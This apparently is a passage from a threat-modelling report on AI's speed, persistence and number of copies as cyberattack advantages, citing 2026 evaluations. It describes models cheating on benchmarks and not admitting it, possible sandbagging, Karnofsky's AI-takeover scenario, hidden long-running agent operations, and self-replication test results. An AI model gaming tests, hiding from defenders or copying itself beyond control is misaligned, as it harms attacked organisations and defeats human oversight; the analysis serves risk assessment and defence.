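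Sometimes the human score is assumed, not measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 comparison of AI and human scores, sets the human score for office and household tasks at 100% because it assumes that people can routinely do them. This baseline has no spread, so it can't be used to calculate a z-score. Designers can also build a human advantage into the choice of tasks. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, every puzzle in that benchmark had to be solvable by people without training. A profile that includes the benchmark is likely to show a trough for AI, which is useful to know about but may be irrelevant to an attack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state the human participants' expertise, time allowance and available resources.

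### When the defender also uses AI

An AI's lead over unaided people can greatly overstate the danger of an attack when the defenders also have AI. An attacker who works fifty times faster than a human has a large advantage over a company whose staff read security alerts in the morning, but a much smaller one over a company whose own AI reads them immediately. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the overall balance between attack and defence as uncertain, partly because critical sectors need reliable tools while attackers can make do with unreliable ones.

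*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured the difference AI defenders make by running the same AI attacker against simulated networks with and without them. In a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets with no defender and between 18 and 21 with an AI defender on a single machine. With a defender on every machine, or one defender controlling all of them, it captured none. In a separate exercise based on a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

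The defenders had the advantage of knowing the network's layout and holding its administrator passwords, and in the company exercise they also had a 30-minute head start. In the 30-machine network, they stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which few real companies could do for long. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) suggests that the need to keep systems running matters a great deal. In its contests, AI defenders patched systems 54.3% of the time, while AI attackers broke in 28.3% of the time, but the defenders' lead disappeared under operational constraints.

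Defending well can also be harder because success is harder to recognise. An attacker knows when it has gained control of a machine, but a defender searching through records doesn't know how many traces of an attack there are to find. Security Today (2026) reported a vendor's test of this kind of search in which the best model found an average of only 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. *When AI leaves the lab*, the UK government's account of a pilot in its departments, adds that people still have to prioritise and review what AI finds, and that AI must not overwhelm them.

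Many organisations will not have an AI defender. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, infrastructure or another country's export rules could cut defenders off from tools that their attackers have. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) worry more about organisations that could improve their defences but don't. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

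Murphy and Stone draw on earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who spends enough could in principle find them all. AI could therefore make a well-funded technology company safer and a small water supplier less safe. A threat modeller should compare the attacker with the defences the likely target has now, and then with the defences it would have if it used AI. The gap between the two results roughly measures what better defence could achieve.

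### Limits of benchmarks as evidence

Tests of AI can become too easy within months. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a finding that AI success rates on one common type of hacking challenge rose from 6% to over 75% in twenty months. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes Anthropic's Mythos as the first model to complete every task in a well-known set of such challenges. Once models reach the top score on a test, it can no longer measure how far ahead of people they are or which model is best.

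Limits on a test can hide ability in a similar way. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, caps how much text a model can process in some of its tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, success rates without the cap would be too high to estimate time horizons reliably. Harder tests help for a while. AISI built two simulated company networks to test long attacks, and a version of Mythos completed the attack in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other.

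A model that scores well on a test may do worse in a real attack. AISI says that its simulated networks lack active defenders and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. Tests of security knowledge resemble real attacks even less. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that language models scored about 70% on them but only 20–40% on attacks with several steps. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason that risk models have to trace how harm would occur and can't rely on isolated measures of capability.

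Averages also hide unevenness within a task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A z-score for "coding" may combine near-perfect work on some programs with frequent failure on others, and an attacker who learns which programs the model handles well can choose targets accordingly.

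Models sometimes get good scores by breaking the rules. One of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' AI attackers captured 19 of 27 targets, but the team threw out the run because the agent had looked up published solutions. The team could verify that only 14 of the captures were legitimate. AISI found that such cheating is widespread and unrelated to how capable a model is, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models called the action wrong less than half the time, so testers can't rely on asking them.

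Other problems make models look weaker than they are. In *ABC-Bench*, some models refused more than 90% of requests, which left too few answers for a confident estimate. A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, and people who download an open-weight model can often train the refusals away. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and might then behave unusually well or do badly on purpose. A high score that testers have checked for cheating shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions. A low score is weaker evidence of what the model can do, because the testers may also have given it too few attempts or the wrong tools.

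## Speed and patience

Published estimates of AI's speed advantage range from 10 to 10,000 times human speed, and both figures are for thinking speed. An attack also depends on acting speed, which is how quickly the system gets something done, including the time it spends waiting for programs to run, pages to load and people to reply. Neither kind of speed matters much unless the attack can succeed before a defender notices and stops it.

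### Thinking, acting and responding

Engineers measure a language model's thinking speed in tokens per second. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, and the count includes the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports on a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Tasks cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes on average. At $40 per million output tokens, the model can't have written more than about 660,000 tokens per task. That gives a rough ceiling of 245 tokens, or 180 words, per second, compared with about one and a half words per second for a fast typist.

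The model still needed those 45 minutes because it wrote so much. Over the whole benchmark, it produced almost four times as many tokens as the median competing system, and it took more than four minutes to begin an answer. O'Shei concludes that it suits overnight jobs, such as checking software or searching for proofs, better than urgent ones. An attacker who had to react to a defender within seconds would need a faster, probably weaker model.

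The best evidence on acting speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than skilled professionals on the software tasks the agents complete. They write code faster, take fewer steps, look up less and often produce a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually. METR gives no exact figure, because the time depends heavily on which company runs the model and what tools surround it. This speedup is below the 10 to 100 times that Amodei expects of a more powerful AI, and far below 10,000 times.

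The speed comparison also covers only successful attempts. Suppose an agent works five times faster than an expert but succeeds in half of its attempts, and its failures take as long as its successes. It needs two attempts on average for each success, so it is only two and a half times faster overall. The lead shrinks further if someone has to check which attempts worked.

New models can change these figures quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants tried to speed up a model-training script with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task. It also compared two AI assistants, so the speed-up over people working without AI could be larger.

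An AI's speed changes the outcome of an attack only when the defender's response time falls between the time the AI needs and the time a human would need. Suppose a break-in takes a skilled human eight hours, with six spent thinking and typing and two spent on scans and downloads that nobody can speed up. An AI that thinks ten times faster needs 2 hours 36 minutes, and one that thinks a thousand times faster needs just over two hours. If the defender responds after four hours, the human fails and both AIs get in. If the defender takes a day, all three get in, and if the defender takes one hour, all three fail.

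Defenders can therefore cancel a speed advantage by responding faster. As reports of quicker attacks have mounted in 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has asked them to do so. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

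Few organisations are close to that standard, judging by the UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite. A company that leaves a known flaw unfixed for a month already gives human attackers plenty of time. Its main protection has been that skilled attackers had better targets, and AI threatens that protection more by making repeated attempts cheap than by working fast.

### Delays that faster thinking leaves in place

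Amdahl's law also applies to faster thinking. The overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the share of the task that speeds up and *n* is the size of that speed-up. Suppose a ten-day project consists of nine days of work an AI can speed up and one day of waiting. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the nine days to 13 minutes, but the project still takes a day and 13 minutes, which is only 9.9 times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

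| Share of the task that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

When faster thinking speeds up 90% of a task, the first tenfold gain in thinking speed makes the whole task about five times faster. A further hundredfold gain less than doubles that. If threat modellers have to choose, they should usually work on estimating the fraction of the task that speeds up (*f*) more precisely, rather than the gain in thinking speed (*n*).

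The share of an attack that is computation, *f*, varies widely. Searching a copy of a program for flaws is almost all computation, so *f* is close to 100%. Making a biological weapon also involves waiting for cells to grow, repeating failed experiments and waiting for supplies. DNA made to order, for example, takes days to produce and ship. Fraud and espionage depend on other people's responses, so an AI that writes a persuasive email in seconds may wait days for a reply or never get one.

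These delays also give defenders a chance to act. In the ten-day project, waiting took up 10% of the time before the speed-up and 99% afterwards. A company that screens DNA orders or a bank that holds a large transfer overnight acts during this waiting time. Such checks remain useful however fast the attacker thinks, unless the attacker can find a way around them.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task with fixed steps, but attackers can often change the task or its steps. An AI could place ten orders at once instead of waiting for each in turn, or plan the next stage while waiting for deliveries. A more skilful AI might design an experiment that works in the first round instead of the fifth, avoiding four rounds of waiting that speed alone could not shorten. It might also choose a different attack that needs no deliveries.

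AI research offers a test of how much these delays matter, because it combines coding, which agents do quickly, with experiments that need scarce computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the same question. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

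Amdahl's law implies that a task done twice as fast must have had at least half of its work sped up. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, such as that a shortage of computing power would have prevented it. He still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A twofold gain is still much smaller than agents' speed advantage in writing code, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

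### Working without tiring

The patience that the lists attribute to AI is several different advantages. One is the ability to work without tiring. A program can work all 168 hours of the week, just over four times a 40-hour working week, not counting any difference in speed. The extra hours help little if the agent forgets what it was doing, so a threat modeller also needs to know how long a task it can complete.

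Time horizons are the usual measure of an AI's ability to do long tasks, although they don't show how long the AI runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a human two hours. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A typical long task would be debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that can be understood only by knowing the previous ones.

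To calculate a horizon, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks. A success rate of 50% or even lower can be enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but an attack that a single mistake would ruin needs a rate closer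 to 99%.

AISI, which tests hacking ability, reports 80% horizons. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, using no more than 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

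Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI had six tasks that would take a human expert eight to 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before these models started to fail.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that METR has had the same difficulty. The update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But no model reached the required standard on open-ended work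 that calls for judgement.

| | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% and 80% |
| Latest result | Past the longest tasks, of 8 to 12 hours | About a working week |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months in February 2026, since exceeded | About 3.6 months in November 2026 |
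| Human times | Measured for over a third of tasks, estimated for the rest | Measured for most tasks, but for few of the long ones |

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If METR's latest rate continued, a horizon of one working week would become one working year in about 20 months. AISI warns against treating its own curve, which describes past results, as a prediction.

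The growth rate of the time horizon is better established than its length at any given moment. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In a March research note, METR said that the choice of tasks often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At that time, METR (2026) had no task longer than 30 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

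Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with human time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Early growth in time horizons may have looked more impressive than it was, but that would not explain the more recent growth.

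A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. Its human participants start without background knowledge of the project, like new freelancers, and would be faster on projects they already knew. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

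Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's comparison converts one measure into another, and part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection he discusses. Even so, errors in the human times could not account for a gap that large.

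The right time horizon for a threat model depends on the kind of work the attack resembles. Breaking into a machine is much like AISI's tests, because the goal is clear and the attacker learns immediately whether an attempt has worked. A long undercover operation has no automatic check and depends on judging people, so it is more like the work that agents still do poorly.

### Repeating attempts

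Patience also means trying again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

At Fable 5.2's benchmark averages, 100 attempts one after another would take 75 hours and cost about $2,650, a modest sum, although a real attack could need more or less work than a benchmark task. A human expert who spent a day on each attempt would need 20 working weeks, and few would continue after 50 failures.

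The 87% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose the model can't break into half of all targets, and each attempt on the other half has a 4% chance of success. The average success rate is still 2% per attempt, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target succeeds only 49% of the time. More attempts help only if the target is vulnerable, in which case at least one of the 100 is almost certain to succeed.

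But an attacker who doesn't care which target they breach can make one attempt on each of 100 targets, which brings the chance of at least one success back to 87%. A model's consistent blind spots may therefore protect a particular power station quite well but do little to protect the electricity industry as a whole. Ransomware gangs can usually pick whichever victim is easiest, but a government that wants to black out one city doesn't have that choice.

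METR's results contain evidence of this kind of dependence. GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded about half the time on tasks of similar length. If its attempts had been independent, five tries would have solved almost every task. But it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, so retrying could have helped only with the rest.

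"Always failed" needs some care because METR runs each task only six times. A task with a 2% chance of success would fail all six runs 89% of the time. Six runs therefore can't distinguish an impossible task from one that rarely succeeds, and a patient attacker can keep trying until a rare success comes. Testers who want to rule out an attack by repetition need far more runs. Even with 150 runs, a task with a 2% chance of success would have about a 5% chance of failing every time.

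Detection limits repetition in another way. Suppose each failure carries a risk *d* that the defender notices and ends the effort. The attacker then keeps trying until either a success or a detection, and the chance that success comes first is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With a 2% chance of success per attempt and a 5% risk of detection per failure, the attacker succeeds about 29% of the time. The effort ends after 14 or 15 attempts on average, so the ability to make thousands is of little use. If the risk of detection were 0.5%, the attacker would succeed 80% of the time, and if it were 20%, only 9%. If the risk stays at 5% but half the targets are impossible and the other half have a 4% success rate per attempt, the attacker succeeds 23% of the time.

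Moderately better detection can therefore do more against a patient attacker than much stronger locks. In the first example, halving the attacker's success rate per attempt, from 2% to 1%, lowers the chance of eventual success from 29% to 17%. Raising the detection risk per attempt from 5% to 20% instead lowers it to 9%. Locking an account after several wrong passwords works on this principle, as does investigating small alarms that staff would normally ignore.

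The formula applies only if detection ends the attacker's effort. An attacker who loses one stolen account and carries on with another has lost only a little time. Repetition is most dangerous when attackers can practise where the defender can't see them. For example, someone who downloads a copy of a program can search it for flaws on a private computer, fail ten thousand times, and then attack only once, with a method that already works.

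An agent can also persist within a single attempt by looking for another route when the first one fails. On its simulated company networks, AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit in its shorter tests, and found that performance would probably still improve with more. The newest models gained the most from larger limits. If a test stops an agent early, the result may therefore depend more on the token limit than on the agent's ability.

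Repetition matters less as skill increases. On one of AISI's earlier networks, the best model succeeded in three of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about six tries for a nearly 90% chance of success. AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat it, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. One model got in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. An attacker with that success rate doesn't need a second try, so a defence that relies on detecting repeated failures would not work.

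### Waiting for months

Some attacks require a patient attacker. The best-known recent example, the attack on XZ Utils, was the work of people, as far as anyone knows. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The next year, other accounts with almost no history complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Tan gradually gained that role and was publishing official versions by 2023.

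In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On many Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about a month later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took roughly half a second longer than usual. Most systems in everyday use had not yet installed the affected versions. Tan may have been one person or a team, and many security specialists suspected a government was responsible.

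The case shows that a well-funded group of people can already pursue a hidden aim for years, so the ability to wait is not new, but AI could make it cheaper. Two years of convincing work on one project is expensive for a human team, which limits how many projects it can infiltrate. Software can sit idle for a month at almost no cost, and large teams of agents could in principle maintain convincing identities on many projects at once.

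Speed would have helped very little. Most of the two years went into earning a maintainer's trust, and a contributor who sent in two years' worth of improvements over a weekend would have aroused suspicion. Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up the other work, because building trust would still take as long. Defenders could take advantage of this by requiring a second person to review every change, or by making new maintainers wait before they can publish a release, though a patient attacker could outlast the waiting period.

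A long wait also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of giving itself away each day. Over 850 days, about the length of the XZ operation before the backdoor appeared, it would have a 43% chance of staying hidden. With a 1% daily chance of giving itself away, it would stay hidden in about one in 5,000 operations. An agent that stayed inactive on most days would do much better, but building trust requires regular activity. The XZ operation was careful and still failed because of a half-second delay.

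Whether AI agents can sustain such an operation is largely untested. METR (2026) judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions on hard tasks, and on an open-ended task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon is more recent but applies to tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI describes its system as an automated research intern that can do work lasting a few days, with people still setting the priorities.

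None of this evidence shows an AI agent pursuing an aim over months without a person prompting it. Time-horizon tests could not show this, because the testers choose the goal and the run ends within hours or days. A task that takes a human a week may take an agent an afternoon, so even a much longer horizon would not show that an agent could keep to a plan through months of interruptions, changed passwords and new colleagues.

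The gap in the evidence matters more for threat models in which an AI acts on its own than for those in which people misuse one. An AI acting on its own would need a goal that lasted from one session to the next, somewhere to store its plans and continued access to computers. Its developer could end the effort unknowingly by retiring the model. A criminal or a government can supply most of what such an AI would lack. They can write down the goal, save the agent's notes and set a timer to restart it each morning, and an open-weight model remains available for as long as they keep the file. The agent then only has to do each day's work well enough to avoid suspicion, and a person can correct it when it drifts.

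## Copying, numbers and coordination

A person who can start one AI agent can also start a hundred. Copying a model means copying a file, and a new copy can begin work within minutes if hardware is available. Each copy has every skill the model gained in training, whereas a company that loses an experienced engineer may need months to find another. Training also gives the copies the same inclinations, which is why lists of AI's advantages often include shared aims.

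What one copy of a model learns during a task stays in its own working text. Other copies find out only if it sends them a message, leaves them notes or contributes data to the model's next round of training. Large numbers of copies are therefore most dangerous when the work divides easily and the copies keep pursuing the same goal.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that numbers alone could threaten civilisation, even if no single AI were cleverer than a skilled person. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", on how much computing power human-level AI would need. He supposes that in about 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training it takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per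 second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the system for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for several hundred million copies running for a year. Karnofsky puts this at over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then increase their number by earning money to rent more hardware and by researching how to run more copies on the same hardware. He concludes that a population this large, with human skills and the aim of disempowering humanity, would be a civilisation-level problem.

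The total depends heavily on the two computing figures. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, the developer could run about 30 million copies for a year instead of 300 million. Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival of human-level AI, and he says the report's central assumptions would give more copies.

The argument also depends on the AIs acting together and surviving attempts to switch them off. Karnofsky assumes a shared hostile aim for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to other essays. He expects the AIs to need at least one "headquarters", a site where they could run servers safe from shutdown. One objection is that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check. He replies that this balance would not help if the AIs sided with each other against people. He says little about how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could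 email each other.

In a published reply, a non-specialist accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but doubts that it depends on such large numbers. Hundreds of millions of new researchers would be hard to employ within a year, because inventions have to be tested, approved by regulators and manufactured before they earn money. Rival governments might also militarise AI research well before then, and the fortified sites they built could give hostile AIs a ready-made headquarters.

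Karnofsky partly anticipates this reply. In an appendix, he considers a world where people deliberately run few human-level AIs, and suggests that even one could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit human helpers and earn money for more hardware. His conclusion therefore does not require a huge starting population. But the AIs in this version still become numerous before they win, and the AIs in the reply benefit from military sites that people have built for them. Anyone who drops the hundreds of millions of copies from a threat model has to say what advantage replaces them.

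### Counting copies today

In September 2026, OpenAI ran a team of AI agents on an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

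Multiplying these figures gives 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours. This total is probably too high, because OpenAI moved agents from other problems partway through. An agent-hour is also not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's time. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 40 tokens (30 words) per second for each agent. They also exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour.

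The same figures give a rough idea of what running more agents would cost. Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents used on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model whose running costs are unknown, but its executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

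| Agents | Running time | Cost at $7.40 per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One week | $124,000 |
| 10,000 | 88 hours | $6.5 million |
| 1 million | One year | $65 billion |
| 300 million | One year | $19 trillion |

A criminal gang could afford the top row, but only governments and the largest companies could consider paying for the third. At these prices, Karnofsky's population would cost a large share of the world's annual output, though cheaper hardware and more efficient models would reduce the cost.

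Hardware also limits how many agents can run. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two. The computation used for training could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that would be 90 trillion, enough to run about 70,000 agents for a year at the Navier–Stokes rate. If training took three months, the same machines could keep about 280,000 agents running continuously.

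This estimate leaves out the computing power needed to read text and the extra computing power that developers now spend on later stages of training, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is still far below Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million, because he assumes a much larger gap between the computing power needed to train a system and the amount needed to run it. Amodei's projection of millions of instances by about 2027 refers to the large clusters that companies are building, and fits better with these figures.

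Actual use is more modest. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. But a company can redirect its agents much faster than it can redirect its staff. OpenAI started its effort on the day it heard rumours that others had solved two famous problems. The rumours turned out to be about related work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and the overlap led to a dispute over credit. Willison sees a parallel in computer security, where a rumour of an unfixed flaw in some software can now be enough to prompt someone to set agents searching for it.

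### Why mathematics suits large numbers

Mathematics suits 10,000 agents unusually well because a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Lean version took another 17 hours to produce and verify, far less time than people would need to read everything the agents had written.

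Without a reliable check, it is hard to pick out the right answers from those of a large number of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding the right answer. On average, ten will be right and 9,990 wrong. A perfect checker picks out the ten. A reviewer who accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones ends up with about 110 answers, of which about 100 are wrong. Adding more agents increases the right and wrong answers in proportion, so still only about 9% of the answers the reviewer accepts will be right.

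Checking also helps during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) points out that a proof can pass or fail and a program can run or crash, so models can learn mathematics and programming by repeated attempts and correction. Learning this way is harder in fields where nobody can say clearly whether an answer is right.

Mathematical work also differs from most attacks in that agents can prove intermediate results separately and combine them later, and a failed proof alerts nobody. Searching a downloaded program for flaws shares these features, so it probably benefits almost as much from extra copies. Laboratory work benefits less, and extra copies may even harm an undercover operation, because any of them could expose it.

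People also did some of the coordination. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, and used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. OpenAI moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The earlier work took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total.

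Nobody has reported running the same model on Navier–Stokes with only 100 agents, so we don't know how much of the success came from the number of agents. The model was much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. The result does show that thousands of agents can contribute to one project without derailing each other's work, at least when people steer them and a computer can check the outcome.

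### Copies that a model makes of itself

OpenAI started its 10,000 agents on its own hardware and could have stopped them. A criminal can also run copies on rented servers, but loses them if the hosting company closes the account. Researchers call it self-replication or autonomous replication when a model breaks into computers and installs itself there. A model that could do this would pose a different danger, because defenders would have to find and disable every copy.

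The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests self-replication with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering four stages: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the file that contains a model's parameters (its "weights"), installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. When AISI introduced the tests, it found that none of five leading models posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded on many parts and were improving rapidly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 simplified tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access.

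AISI tests the stages separately, which can make the whole process look easier than it is. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. A real attempt would also have to stay hidden throughout.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested self-replication from start to finish in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). They told agents to break into another computer on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there. The results exclude runs in which the agent refused.

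| Agent | Model it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
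| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

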